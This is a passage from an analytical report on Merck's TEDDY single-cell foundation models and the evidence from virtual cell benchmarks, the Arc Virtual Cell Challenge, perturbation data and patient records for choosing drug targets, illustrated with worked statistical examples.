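L = E[−log p(hidden gene | c)] + E[−log p(disease | c) − log p(tissue | c) − log p(cell type | c) − log p(sex | c)]

In this formula, c is the visible part of the cell, p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and E is the average over all cells and hidden genes. The penalty −log p is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and it grows as p falls.

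Suppose the model gives CD3E a probability of 8% in the five-gene cell. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.53. Suppose it also gives 60% to the correct disease label (a penalty of 0.51), 80% to the correct tissue (0.22), 90% to the correct cell type (0.11) and 50% to the correct sex (0.69). The total penalty is 4.06. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the total, and moves to the next batch of 256 cells.

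An 8% probability for the right gene is realistic. Chevalier and colleagues report an average gene penalty of 2.48 for a TEDDY-G model with 70 million parameters, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. Picking a gene at random from the vocabulary would be right 0.002% of the time.

TEDDY-X gets a different puzzle. It receives the name of the hidden gene and has to predict where the gene ranks, on the scale in the last column of the table. Its penalty for each gene, apart from a constant, is half the squared error:

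½ (r − f)²

If the true value r for CD3E is 0.5 and the model predicts f = 0.1, the penalty is 0.08. TEDDY-X has the same label task.

TEDDY-G recognised disease better than the other variant at every size the team compared, so the team ran the remaining tests on TEDDY-G alone. The added labels helped both variants on new donors and did not make TEDDY-G worse at filling in genes. Other researchers have found that training on very detailed cell-type labels can distort the relationships between cells, but the team argues that broad labels avoid this.

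### Recognising disease in new people

Before training, Chevalier and colleagues set aside cells from 82 donors. They then fine-tuned TEDDY-G, training it further on one narrow task, with cells from 524 other donors. For each cell, the model had to classify the donor as healthy or as having one of 13 diseases, including multiple sclerosis.

The largest TEDDY-G model correctly classified 72% of the cells from the 82 new donors, compared with 64% for the best rivals, Nicheformer and scGPT. Because some diseases had far more cells than others, the team also reported a weighted F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each disease. TEDDY-G scored 0.68, and the next-best score was 0.56. The team did not report a separate result for multiple sclerosis.

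This is a clear improvement over the other models, but a model can do well on such a test for the wrong reason. If most of the cells with a given disease came from one laboratory, the model may have learned to recognize how that laboratory prepares cells. Testing on new donors doesn't rule this out if they took part in the same studies as the training donors.

A harder test used five diseases that the team had kept out of the initial training. The team still trained the model on labelled cells from two thirds of the donors in each dataset, then tested it on the remaining third. Half of the cells came from sick people, so guessing would score 0.50.

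| Disease | Donors | TEDDY-G, fine-tuned | Nicheformer, fine-tuned | TEDDY-G, frozen | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 25 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.75 ± 0.18 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.08 |
| Stomach cancer | 9 | 0.56 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 25 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.03 |
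| Paediatric Crohn's disease | 16 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.20 |

"Frozen" means that the team did not change TEDDY's parameters and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They applied logistic regression, a standard statistical method, directly to the gene counts.

When fine-tuned, TEDDY-G and Nicheformer both average 0.71 across the five diseases, so TEDDY's lead on new donors disappears. The frozen version does better, probably because fine-tuning 400 million parameters on a couple of dozen people lets the model memorise them. The rheumatoid arthritis score jumps from chance level to 0.93. The model could have picked up the disease itself, or a difference in how laboratories handled blood from patients and from healthy volunteers.

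The Crohn's disease result is the most relevant to the Mayo agreement, but it is too uncertain to be of much use. The score was 0.74 with a spread of 0.18, a range from barely better than guessing (0.56) to excellent (0.92). The dataset has 61,244 cells, but they come from only 16 people, and each round of testing used about five of those people. More cells from the same people would hardly reduce the uncertainty. This is one reason the undisclosed number of Mayo patients with molecular data matters so much.

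The labels are also imprecise, because a cell counts as diseased if its donor was ill, even though many cells in a patient with Crohn's disease are normal. No model could score 100% unless illness left a trace in every cell, and nobody knows what the highest possible score is.

In another test, the team ran data from 536,207 gut cells through TEDDY-G without training it further. The cells came from people with ulcerative colitis, people with Crohn's disease and people with neither. The team then checked whether cells of the same type ended up close together in the model's output. On a combined score from 0 to 1, TEDDY-G got 0.76 for moderately detailed cell types, compared with 0.67 for Cell2Sentence, a model of similar size. TEDDY-G also separated two closely related kinds of T cell that Cell2Sentence mixed up. This is useful for sorting tissue samples, but biologists had already named all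 of these cell types.

### What a larger model would gain

Developers of language models got much of their progress by making the models bigger. Chevalier and colleagues trained TEDDY-G in several sizes and fitted a curve to the final penalty on held-out cells:

L ≈ 14.95 × N^(−0.10)

N is the number of parameters. The curve gives a penalty of 2.46 for 70 million parameters and 2.06 for 400 million. For 4 billion it would give 1.64, so making the model ten times larger cuts the penalty by about a fifth. Halving the penalty of the 400-million-parameter model would take a model roughly 1,000 times larger, with 400 billion parameters.

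Even this is a little optimistic, because going from 160 to 400 million parameters improved the model less than the curve predicts. In the test on new donors, the three main sizes had F1 scores of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68, from smallest to largest. The drop between the last two is within the noise. Training on more cells also lowered the penalty, but Merck would probably gain little from building a larger TEDDY on the same sort of data.

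### A gene switched off on the computer

One of the tests did try to look at cause and effect. The gene GATA4 makes a protein that controls other genes in heart muscle. The team took data from 236 fetal heart muscle cells, set the activity of GATA4 to zero, and ran each cell through TEDDY-G before and after the change. For every other gene, they compared the two lists of numbers that the model produced:

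s = (before · after) / (|before| × |after|)

This measure, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Genes that GATA4 controls directly should change most, genes it affects through other genes should change less, and housekeeping genes, which keep any cell running, should change least.

TEDDY-G predicted this order correctly, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁰ or smaller. Geneformer, an older model, separated GATA4's targets from the housekeeping genes but could not distinguish direct targets from indirect ones.

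The very small p-values show only that the pattern was consistent across the 236 cells, all of which were used to test the same gene in the same model. The experiment doesn't show whether TEDDY would succeed with a second gene, and it didn't check whether the activity of any gene would go up or down. The team relied on an existing list of GATA4's targets instead of switching off GATA4 in these cells to compare.

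Merck has made larger claims in public. Iya Khalil, its head of data, AI and genome sciences, said in an interview that the company had been able to "distinguish causal regulatory signals from downstream effects" and improve how it prioritises targets (Raley, 2025, *Progressing Precision Medicine Discovery With AI*). The GATA4 test seems to be the only published support for the first claim. For the second, Khalil named no target that TEDDY had found or ruled out.

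The published tests also fall far short of showing whether a drug against a particular protein will make patients better, which is what Merck needs to know. A model can recognise Crohn's disease in a cell without indicating which protein to block. Even a correct prediction that blocking a protein calms an immune cell would not show whether a chemist can make a drug for it, or whether the drug would harm the liver.

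Merck could get closer with a historical test. It could train a model only on data from before certain drugs entered trials, have it rank those drugs' targets for each disease, and check whether the targets of drugs that later worked rank above the targets of those that failed. For example, it could check whether the model would have ranked TL1A, the target of Merck's tulisokibart, higher for ulcerative colitis than for lung scarring. Chevalier and colleagues report no such test.

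### Why watching cells does not establish cause

Nearly all of TEDDY's training data are observational, meaning that someone took a sample and measured the cells without altering them first. Such data show which genes are active together, but not which gene is responsible.

Imagine two genes, A and B, in the gut. Inflammation switches on both, and neither affects the other. Half of the cells are inflamed. In inflamed cells each gene is active 90% of the time, and in calm cells 10% of the time. A model trained on these cells would find that A is an excellent guide to B:

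P(B active | A active) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(B active | A inactive) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Disabling A in every cell would leave B active in 50% of them, as before, even though the figures might suggest that a drug against A would bring B down from 82% to 18%. If a company chose A as its target, its drug would do nothing for the patient even if it worked perfectly on A.

More observational data wouldn't help, since a billion such cells would give the same 82% and 18%. The GATA4 result has the same problem. The model may well have ranked GATA4's direct targets first only because their activity follows GATA4's most closely. If so, its answer was right, but the method would fail for a pair like A and B.

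Mayo's patient records are mostly observational too. Patients who take a drug differ from those who don't, and a high level of a protein in sick people may be a result of the disease rather than a cause. Inherited gene variants are a partial exception, because people have them before they fall ill.

Perturbation data avoid the problem. If an experimenter randomly picks which cells lose gene A, inflamed and calm cells are equally likely to lose it, so any difference in B must come from A. In the example, B would be active in 50% of the cells with A disabled and 50% of the untouched cells, correctly showing that A has no effect on B.

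### The Billion Cell Atlas

Merck joined a project to produce such data on a very large scale about a month before announcing its agreement with Mayo. Illumina, the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, introduced its Billion Cell Atlas on 13 January 2026, with Merck, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly as founding participants (Illumina, 2026). Illumina is using the gene-editing technology CRISPR to switch all 20,000 or so human genes on and off in more than 200 cell lines, and is measuring the response of one billion individual cells. The cell lines are relevant to immune disorders, cancer and other diseases. The atlas is the first part of a plan for five billion cells over three years.

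If Illumina tests every gene in both directions in 200 cell lines, there are 8 million combinations, so a billion cells leaves an average of only 125 for each. Averaging over 125 cells reduces random variation by a factor of about 11, which is enough to detect strong effects. But many genes produce so little RNA that the machine detects none in most cells, and small changes in those genes will be easy to miss.

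Illumina says that Merck will use the data to train its own foundation models and to build virtual cell models, "with the aim of improving prediction of disease indications". An indication is a disease for which a company develops a drug. This is the clearest public statement of what Merck wants from a virtual cell. Merck faced a choice of indications with tulisokibart, which might suit several diseases. The plan also fits the TEDDY paper, which singled out large-scale data from interventions as a priority and suggested fine-tuning models on such data to predict what happens when a gene is disabled.

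Illumina (2026) reported that by 16 July it had sequenced more than 350 million cells, about a third of the planned billion, and produced six petabytes of data. If sequencing has continued at the same pace since January, Illumina should reach a billion cells around the middle of 2027. Any virtual cell that Merck trained on the atlas by the end of 2026 would therefore have used an incomplete version.

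Some evidence already suggests that the data are useful. In November, Illumina's own AI team won a public contest to predict the effect of disabling genes in unfamiliar cells, using a model that relied on the atlas. But DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that second place went to two independent researchers who used only published data.

The atlas won't give Merck much of an advantage over AstraZeneca or Lilly, which are also members. Its cell lines grow in dishes, without the blood vessels, bacteria and neighbouring cells of a real gut. CRISPR may also silence a gene almost completely for days, while a drug usually blocks part of a protein's activity for some hours. An effect in the atlas is good evidence about cause, but only in that type of cell under those conditions. Patient data reflect conditions in the body but are weaker evidence about cause, which is the best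 scientific argument for having both. Merck could compare the two gene by gene even if Mayo forbids it to mix the data.

### Merck's newer models

Merck does not appear to have published a model trained on the atlas, or any model designed to predict how cells respond to a change. It may well have unpublished ones, since Illumina's announcement refers to Merck's "proprietary" models.

Merck's main published work on single-cell models in 2026 is about the machinery inside them. In TEDDY and most similar models, the weights that a gene gives to all the others must add up to 1. If three regulators matter equally to a gene, each can get at most a third, and a fourth would lower the share of the rest. Biology has no such rule, because several proteins can act on one gene at full strength. Sadashivaiah and colleagues replaced the usual formula, called softmax, with one that calculates each weight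 separately:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score + b)))

The score measures how relevant one gene is to another, and b corrects for the length of the list. All three regulators can now have weights close to 1.

Across six datasets, the new models separated cell types 25% better than otherwise similar models with softmax, and they trained up to 10% faster. In a stress test with lists of about 8,000 genes, training broke down with softmax but remained stable with the new formula. Longer lists would let the models include most of the genes now excluded by the 2,048-gene limit. These are worthwhile improvements to the first stage of building a virtual cell, but they don't make observational data more informative about cause and effect.

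Merck also wants models that use more than RNA data. TEDDY's developers planned to add other molecular measurements. Khalil also told Raley about a project with Harvard Medical School, announced in April 2025, to build multimodal models that find biomarkers for immunological diseases. All three diseases in the Mayo agreement involve the immune system, so the Harvard project may prove more relevant to the agreement than TEDDY.

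TEDDY would be easy to bring to Mayo because Merck has put trained versions online for anyone to download, but suitable data would be difficult to find. The model needs single-cell RNA sequencing data and can't use clinical notes, scans or ordinary blood tests. Hospitals rarely do this sequencing as part of normal care, so Merck would depend on patients who had given tissue for research, or on new samples of the kind Mayo offers to collect through Orchestrate.

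## How well do virtual cell models predict what real cells do?

In the hardest public test so far, which ended in November 2026, the best model closed a little less than half the gap in accuracy between a crude guess and a repeat of the laboratory experiment. It distinguished the effects of different genes well but was poor at identifying which other genes each one would affect. Merck does not appear to have published results from any such test, so other developers' results are the best guide to what it can expect.

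In these tests, researchers train a model on some perturbation data (measurements of cells after a deliberate change) and have it predict results they held back. The difficulty depends on what they hold back. It may be the results for a gene or drug that was never tested in the training data, for a cell type that was included only in its undisturbed state, or for cells from a new person.

### Simple formulas against deep learning

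In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared how well seven deep learning models and some one-line formulas predict the effects of gene perturbations. Five of the models were, like TEDDY, foundation models trained on single-cell data: scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE. The team had to adapt the last three, which were not designed for this task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were built to predict perturbation effects.

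The first test used K562 leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits. The rival formula simply adds the two separate effects:

prediction = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

The formula y(A) + y(B) − y(0) predicts a gene's activity when A and B are both changed. Here y(A) and y(B) are the gene's measured activity after changing A or B alone, and y(0) is its activity in undisturbed cells. If changing A alone raises a gene's activity from 5 to 7 and changing B alone raises it from 5 to 6, the formula predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. All seven models had larger errors than the formula on the 1,000 most active genes.

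Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict the cases where the genes together do more or less than that sum. The team found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. No deep learning model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change, although deep learning ought to have an advantage here.

The second test used three datasets from two cell lines. The models had to predict the effect of turning down single genes that had not been altered in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that averaged all the changes in the training data.

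A linear model first trained on separate perturbation data consistently beat every other method. For two of the three datasets, that separate data came from a different cell line. The training of scGPT and scFoundation on cell atlases helped only slightly. This supports Merck's decision to join the Billion Cell Atlas, but it is a bad sign for TEDDY, whose training data are nearly all observational.

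Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by asking the models' developers to check their code and by giving UCE part of the answer. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. *Systema*, a study of ten datasets from five cell lines, similarly found that the average did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

### Why the average is hard to beat

This hypothetical example has three drugs and four genes. Two of the genes respond to almost any kind of stress, so all three drugs affect them equally. The numbers are changes in gene activity, and the drugs in the training data had the same average effect as these three.

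| | Stress gene 1 | Stress gene 2 | Gene X | Gene Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, true effect | +4 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Drug B, true effect | +4 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Drug C, true effect | +4 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Average, predicted for every drug | +4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's prediction for A | +3 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Model's prediction for B | +3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Model's prediction for C | +3 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

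When the squared errors are added up for each drug, predicting the average gives totals of 1, 2 and 1, a mean of 1.33. Predicting no change would give a mean of 26.33, so the average removes 95% of the error. The model's total is 2 for every drug, so it looks worse than the average on this measure.

Suppose X is an inflammatory signal that Merck wants to lower. Only drug B lowers it. The model identifies B, but the average can't help Merck choose because it gives the same prediction for all three drugs. Correlation is no better as a test, because the average correlates at least 0.96 with each drug's true effect.

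A discrimination score reveals the problem. For each drug, the score is the share of wrong drugs whose true effects are further from the prediction than the right drug's, with ties counted as half. The model scores 1. The average scores 0.75 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C, for a mean of 0.5, the same as random guessing would give.

### The reply from the other side

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attribute most of the poor results to the metrics rather than the models. They propose metrics that clearly separate a negative control, which has no information about the particular genetic change, from a positive control, which is about as good as a prediction can get. A metric can't measure a model's skill if both controls score nearly the same on it.

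*Diversity by Design* (2025) uses the same kind of scale and also explains why models drift towards the average. The real effect of a change is diluted among thousands of genes that say little about it, so ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn it. The remedy is to weight the errors:

weighted error = Σ w × (predicted − true)²

The sum runs over all genes, and w is larger for the more informative ones. In the example, a weight of 0.2 for the stress genes and 1 for X and Y would give the model an error of 0.4, while the error of the average would stay at 1.33. The model would now rank ahead of the average, even though the predictions are the same. Models trained with weighted errors also performed better.

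The critics accept part of this. In 2025 slides for an industry workshop at EMBL, the European laboratory where Huber works, he and Ahlmann-Eltze presented *Systema* and Miller's proposal as alternatives. They also noted that differences shared by all changed cells inflate a popular correlation score. *Systema* addresses this by measuring how well a model predicts one change relative to the others. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

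The reply is right that unweighted error can hide a model's useful predictive skill. But anyone who chooses the weights can also choose which model wins, so a more convincing test is a contest whose organisers set the scoring rules in advance and withhold the answers.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has run such a contest twice. In 2025, it gave teams data on how turning down some genes affected human embryonic stem cells, and asked them to predict the effect of turning down other genes in the same cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

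Arc scored each entry on discrimination, on finding the right set of affected genes, and on average error across all genes. Almost every model had a larger error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise scores worse than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures.

Teams also discovered that they could raise their discrimination score by exaggerating. Arc measured the distance between a prediction p and a true effect q by adding up the differences over all genes. If a team multiplies its prediction by a large number k, the distance becomes roughly:

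Σ |kp − q| ≈ k Σ |p| − Σ sign(p) × q

The first term is the same for every candidate q, so the second term determines which candidate is closest. The second term depends on whether the prediction has the right direction for each gene and ignores the predicted size. Arc said this was not a bug as such, but gmdbioinformatics reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that random data put through such transformations sometimes outscored the top models.

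The $100,000 first prize in Arc's challenge went to a team from BioMap Research, which fed ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene responds to any change, into its neural network. Arc added a second $100,000 prize for the best average rank across seven measures, and Altos Labs won it. Turbine's account of its own entry, *How did we get a regression model to the top*, concedes that the challenge was not difficult enough to settle whether virtual cells exist.

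Arc supplied no training data for the 2026 challenge. Teams saw only undisturbed cells from six cell lines and had to predict the effect of turning down 300 genes in each. Three lines were for practice and three for the final test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many cells that matter in disease are hard or impossible to alter in a laboratory, so a model is most useful if it can apply results from cells that are easier to work with to those that are not.

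Arc also adopted a scale of the kind that Miller had called for. The total was the average of six scores, each calculated as:

s = (u − b) / (a − b)

In this formula, u is the model's result, b is the result of always predicting the average response, and a is the result of comparing one half of the real cells with the other half. A score of 0 therefore means no better than the average, and 1 means as good as repeating the experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, give the final results for the top three of 807 teams:

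| What the score measures | Illumina | FlowState | X-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the 300 genes' effects apart | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Error in average activity | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Error on the genes that really change | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Ranking affected genes, with the right direction | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Direction of change across the predicted list | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Overlap of predicted and real lists of affected genes | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
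| Total | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The overlap score is the most worrying for a drug company. On the practice lines, Illumina's result works out to an overlap of about 6%, compared with 40% between the two halves of the real data. According to DeepTech, turning down one gene usually changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if a list of 500 genes included all 30 that actually change, the overlap would be only 6%. A scientist using that list to look for side effects would investigate hundreds of genes that don't change.

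Most teams did far worse than the leaders. On the practice leaderboard, 540 of 1,458 teams scored below 0, and the median score was 0.07. Wang and colleagues scored 0.11 in their first days by averaging the responses that other laboratories had measured in related cell lines. AI agents then did most of the work on improving their entry over a month, for about $7,700. The entry finished 102nd in the final test.

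The top five teams all used a more careful version of the same idea. They started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cells. X-team, from the drug company Xaira, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but the team combined the model's output with existing measurements and then applied a statistical correction.

The results therefore partly support both sides of the dispute. On a well-calibrated scale, the best methods clearly beat the average, as Miller and colleagues would expect. But much of their performance came from looking up earlier experiments, and a large neural network was not enough to win.

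### Unseen genes, cells and patients

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful comparison across different kinds of test. It evaluates six prediction models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies.

When neither gene in a pair had appeared in the training data, the models got the direction of the effect wrong for about 36% of the most strongly affected genes. That fell to 23% when both genes had appeared, separately or in other pairs. Even with both genes in the training data, every model found fewer than 10 of the 50 most affected genes on average.

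For drugs not in their training data, the CPA and Latent Additive models predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but their predicted changes were less than 30% of the real size. A simple linear model came closest to the right size but got the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Neither type of model would help Merck much in choosing a dose to try.

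An average can also hide large differences between individual predictions. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* finds that, across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the predictions but fail to explain real, repeatable effects in others. A company interested in one target needs to know which group that target belongs to.

The 2026 challenge is the best evidence on unseen cell types, although public data from two other cell lines covered 298 of its 300 genes. The models' main fault was treating different cells too much alike. DeepTech reports that Arc compared the predicted effects of the same gene in different cell lines and found similarities of 0.77 to 0.89 among the ten leading practice entries, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models also did clearly worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line that reacted more strongly than the other two test lines. Treating cells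 too much alike matters a good deal here because a drug for bowel disease has to work in particular gut and immune cells.

The evidence is weakest for predictions about unseen patients. Mao and colleagues tested nine methods on a well-known dataset of lupus patients' blood cells treated in a dish with interferon beta. For new donors, all nine methods' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the real results, but only about 35% of the genes they ranked among the 50 most affected were in the real top 50. As in the example with three drugs, the high correlations may mostly reflect a response that all donors share.

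Deep learning does not have a clear advantage here either. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* tested how well methods predict a new group of cells' response to a stimulus from the response of other cells. A simple calibration did at least as well as four deep learning models on four datasets.

### Would more data solve the problem?

Illumina's win is the strongest sign that more perturbation data help. It finished 0.105 ahead of second place, while only 0.020 separated second from seventh. Its atlas is more likely than public data to contain a cell line similar to one in the test. Illumina's statistical method may also have contributed to the lead, since it gave more weight to the experiments that seemed most relevant. FlowState came second after carefully cleaning public data from 128 studies.

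Adding training data carelessly can make a model's predictions worse. When Mao and colleagues added one K562 dataset, all six of their measures improved on average, but adding another from the same source made all six worse. Adjusting each study's data using its undisturbed cells as a reference raised the share of correct directions from 57% to between 61% and 63%, a modest gain for data from a single cell line.

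The next large public dataset may come from a partnership between Arc Institute, Tahoe Therapeutics and Biohub, the nonprofit set up by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Arc announced that Tahoe will measure more than 120 million cells across 225,000 "drug–patient interactions", an average of about 530 cells each. The partners will share the data among themselves first and release them publicly later, but they gave no date.

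A "drug–patient interaction" is a laboratory measurement of cells, not a record of a person taking a drug. The data could still help fill a gap, because most existing screens use only a few cell lines and capture little of how people differ. The data are still private, so they can't have affected public benchmarks.

Biohub is also leading a much larger programme, the Virtual Biology Initiative. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026), published in October, puts the commitments at $1.8 billion. The US Department of Energy will provide more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together will provide $300 million. The National Institutes of Health will contribute data from more than $500 million of past federal spending. pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026) reports that the programme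 began in April with $500 million, which appears to make up the rest. So only about $800 million of the total was new in October, and not all of that is cash.

Public data on this scale would help Merck, but they would help its competitors just as much.

### From a dish to a patient

A perfect score in the Virtual Cell Challenge would mean that a model could replace a particular laboratory experiment, but not that it could predict whether a drug helps a patient, since the experiment itself can't do that. A dish of cells can't show how the body clears a drug from the blood or how a disease develops over years. Turbine also describes RNA as only a "fingerprint" of what goes on inside a cell, so the company wants people to test virtual cells on the task they are meant for.

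Mayo's records could provide such a test. Researchers could choose patients with ulcerative colitis who gave a gut sample before starting a drug that blocks the inflammatory signal TNF. The model would use the activity of each patient's cells to predict how blocking TNF would change those cells. If some of the patients gave another sample during treatment, researchers could compare the predicted changes with the real ones. They could also check whether the patients with the largest predicted fall in inflammation were the ones who went into remission.

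Suppose that 40 of 100 patients went into remission. A model that predicts failure for everyone would be right 60% of the time but useless, much like the average in the gene tests. Suppose another model picks out 50 likely responders, and 30 of them (60%) went into remission, compared with 10 of the other 50 (20%). If these rates held up in new patients, Merck could enrol the likely responders in a trial and would need far fewer people to see whether the drug worked.

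But the model may only have picked out people with milder disease, who would do better on any drug. Researchers could check this with patients who took a drug that works differently. If the predicted responders did equally well on that drug, the model is identifying people who are less ill, not people who need a TNF blocker. Its predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast based on what the doctor already knew, such as the patient's age, blood tests and earlier treatment.

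Such a test would fit Merck and Mayo's stated plan to validate AI models with patient data, though they have not described one. It would work only for drugs that patients have already taken. If a model passed for several existing drugs, its predictions about a new target would deserve more trust, but they would still be extrapolations.

Patient data could also show how inherited differences change a cell's behaviour. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues write in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that single-cell atlases usually include too few donors to link genetic variants to gene activity. Mayo could help fill that gap if enough of its patients have both a sequenced genome and measurements of the relevant cells.

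## Does evidence from patients lead to better drug targets?

Evidence from inherited gene variants probably does lead to better drug targets. When variants in or near the gene for a target affect people's risk of a disease, drugs against that target have reached the market about 2.6 times as often as others. Nobody has shown a similar advantage for targets that companies picked with AI. The best-known drug with such a target, rentosertib, only entered its Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

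### How often drugs fail, and why

About 1 in 15 drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 of 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2, 55% in Phase 3 and 92% at regulatory review:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

Phase 2 is still the hardest step, but Phase 1's success rate has changed the most, falling from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the most recent years. Norstella partly attributes this to biomarkers, which let companies drop a drug early if it doesn't have the expected biological effect. To that extent the decline is good news, since failing in Phase 1 costs far less than failing in Phase 3.

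Merck and Mayo are starting in fields where drugs have fairly typical success rates. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which covers 2000 to 2018, puts the overall chance of success at 8.5% for all drugs, 8.2% for gastrointestinal drugs, 8.5% for skin drugs and 6.7% for central nervous system drugs.

Better targets could prevent only some of these failures. *Phase II failures* covers 87 drugs that failed in Phase 2 between 2008 and 2010 and for which companies gave a reason. Of these, 51% failed because they didn't work well enough, 29% for strategic reasons, and 19% for safety reasons. If perfect targets had turned every efficacy failure into a success, a Phase 2 success rate of 28% would have risen to about 65%. That is an upper limit, and no method will come close to it.

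Business decisions play a larger part in more recent figures, and were the leading reason for terminating Phase 2 and 3 trials between 2013 and 2023, according to an analysis that Epistemic AI (2026) publicised. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* adds that such terminations roughly doubled over the period. These figures are compatible with the older ones, because a trial that runs to the end and finds no benefit is a failure but not a termination.

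Companies may also cite a "business decision" when they stop a trial because of disappointing data. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that the odds of having genetic evidence to support the target were 27% lower for stopped trials, a difference we wouldn't expect if companies stopped trials for purely commercial reasons.

### From patient records to a target

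To look for a new ulcerative colitis target at Mayo, Merck would first have to work out which patients have the disease. This is difficult because doctors sometimes enter a diagnosis code for the disease when they order a test to rule it out.

In a hypothetical set of a million records, 5,000 belong to people who have colitis. A search for the colitis code finds 90% of the real cases (4,500) but also picks up 1% of everyone else (9,950), so only 31% of the resulting group has colitis. A stricter search, for two codes and a prescription for a bowel drug, might find 80% of the real cases (4,000) and pick up 0.1% of the others (995), so 80% of the resulting group would have colitis. In the first group, any genetic difference between patients and healthy people would appear less than a third of its true size.

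Merck would then divide the patients by how their disease developed or how they responded to treatment. Merck's Iya Khalil described this approach for atopic disease in *Decoding disease with data* (Buntz, 2024). Many patients don't respond to the newer drugs, so Merck wants to compare them, at the genetic and molecular level, with those who do.

Missing data can distort these groups. A patient with no recent blood test may be well, since doctors order tests when they are worried, or may have moved to another hospital. An analyst who drops everyone with gaps in their record is left with mostly the sicker patients, while one who treats a gap as good health counts people who moved away as cured.

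Researchers then look for genes or proteins that differ between the groups. If they tested 20,000 genes at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 1,000 would pass by luck. Studies that scan the whole genome therefore use a stricter threshold of 0.00000005, which is 5% divided by a million, roughly the number of independent variants they test.

A strict threshold doesn't help when the difference is real but something other than the disease caused it. Steroids suppress many immune genes. If most of the colitis patients take steroids and the healthy volunteers don't, the disease will seem to have suppressed those genes, and a drug that reversed the effect might make patients worse. The best remedy is to take samples at diagnosis, before treatment. Mayo may have few such samples from referred patients, since people often go to a specialist centre after other treatments have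 failed.

When most patients in a dataset have similar ancestry, researchers are more likely to miss real targets than to find false ones. Some of the clearest evidence for the cholesterol drug target PCSK9, the classic success of human genetics, came from variants that disable the gene. About 1 in 40 Black Americans carry these variants, but they are very rare in white Americans, so a study of white patients alone would have missed them. Most people in the Midwest, where Mayo has its main hospital, are white, so the data from São Paulo and Seoul could be more useful to Merck than their share of the patients suggests.

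### A false lead from referral

Referral can make a genetic variant look important to a disease it doesn't affect. In an invented example, a region has 10,000 people with ulcerative colitis. One in ten carries a variant that causes joint pain but has no effect on the bowel. Colitis is severe in 20% of both carriers and non-carriers. Patients are more likely to go to the specialist centre if they have severe colitis, joint pain or both.

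| | In the region | Share who go to the centre | At the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, severe colitis | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Carriers, mild colitis | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| Non-carriers, severe colitis | 1,800 | 50% | 900 |
| Non-carriers, mild colitis | 7,200 | 5% | 360 |

At the centre, 120 of 320 carriers (38%) have severe colitis, compared with 900 of 1,260 non-carriers (71%). The variant seems to cut the risk of severe disease almost in half. A company that believed this might develop a drug to imitate the variant, but the drug would make people's joints sore without helping their colitis.

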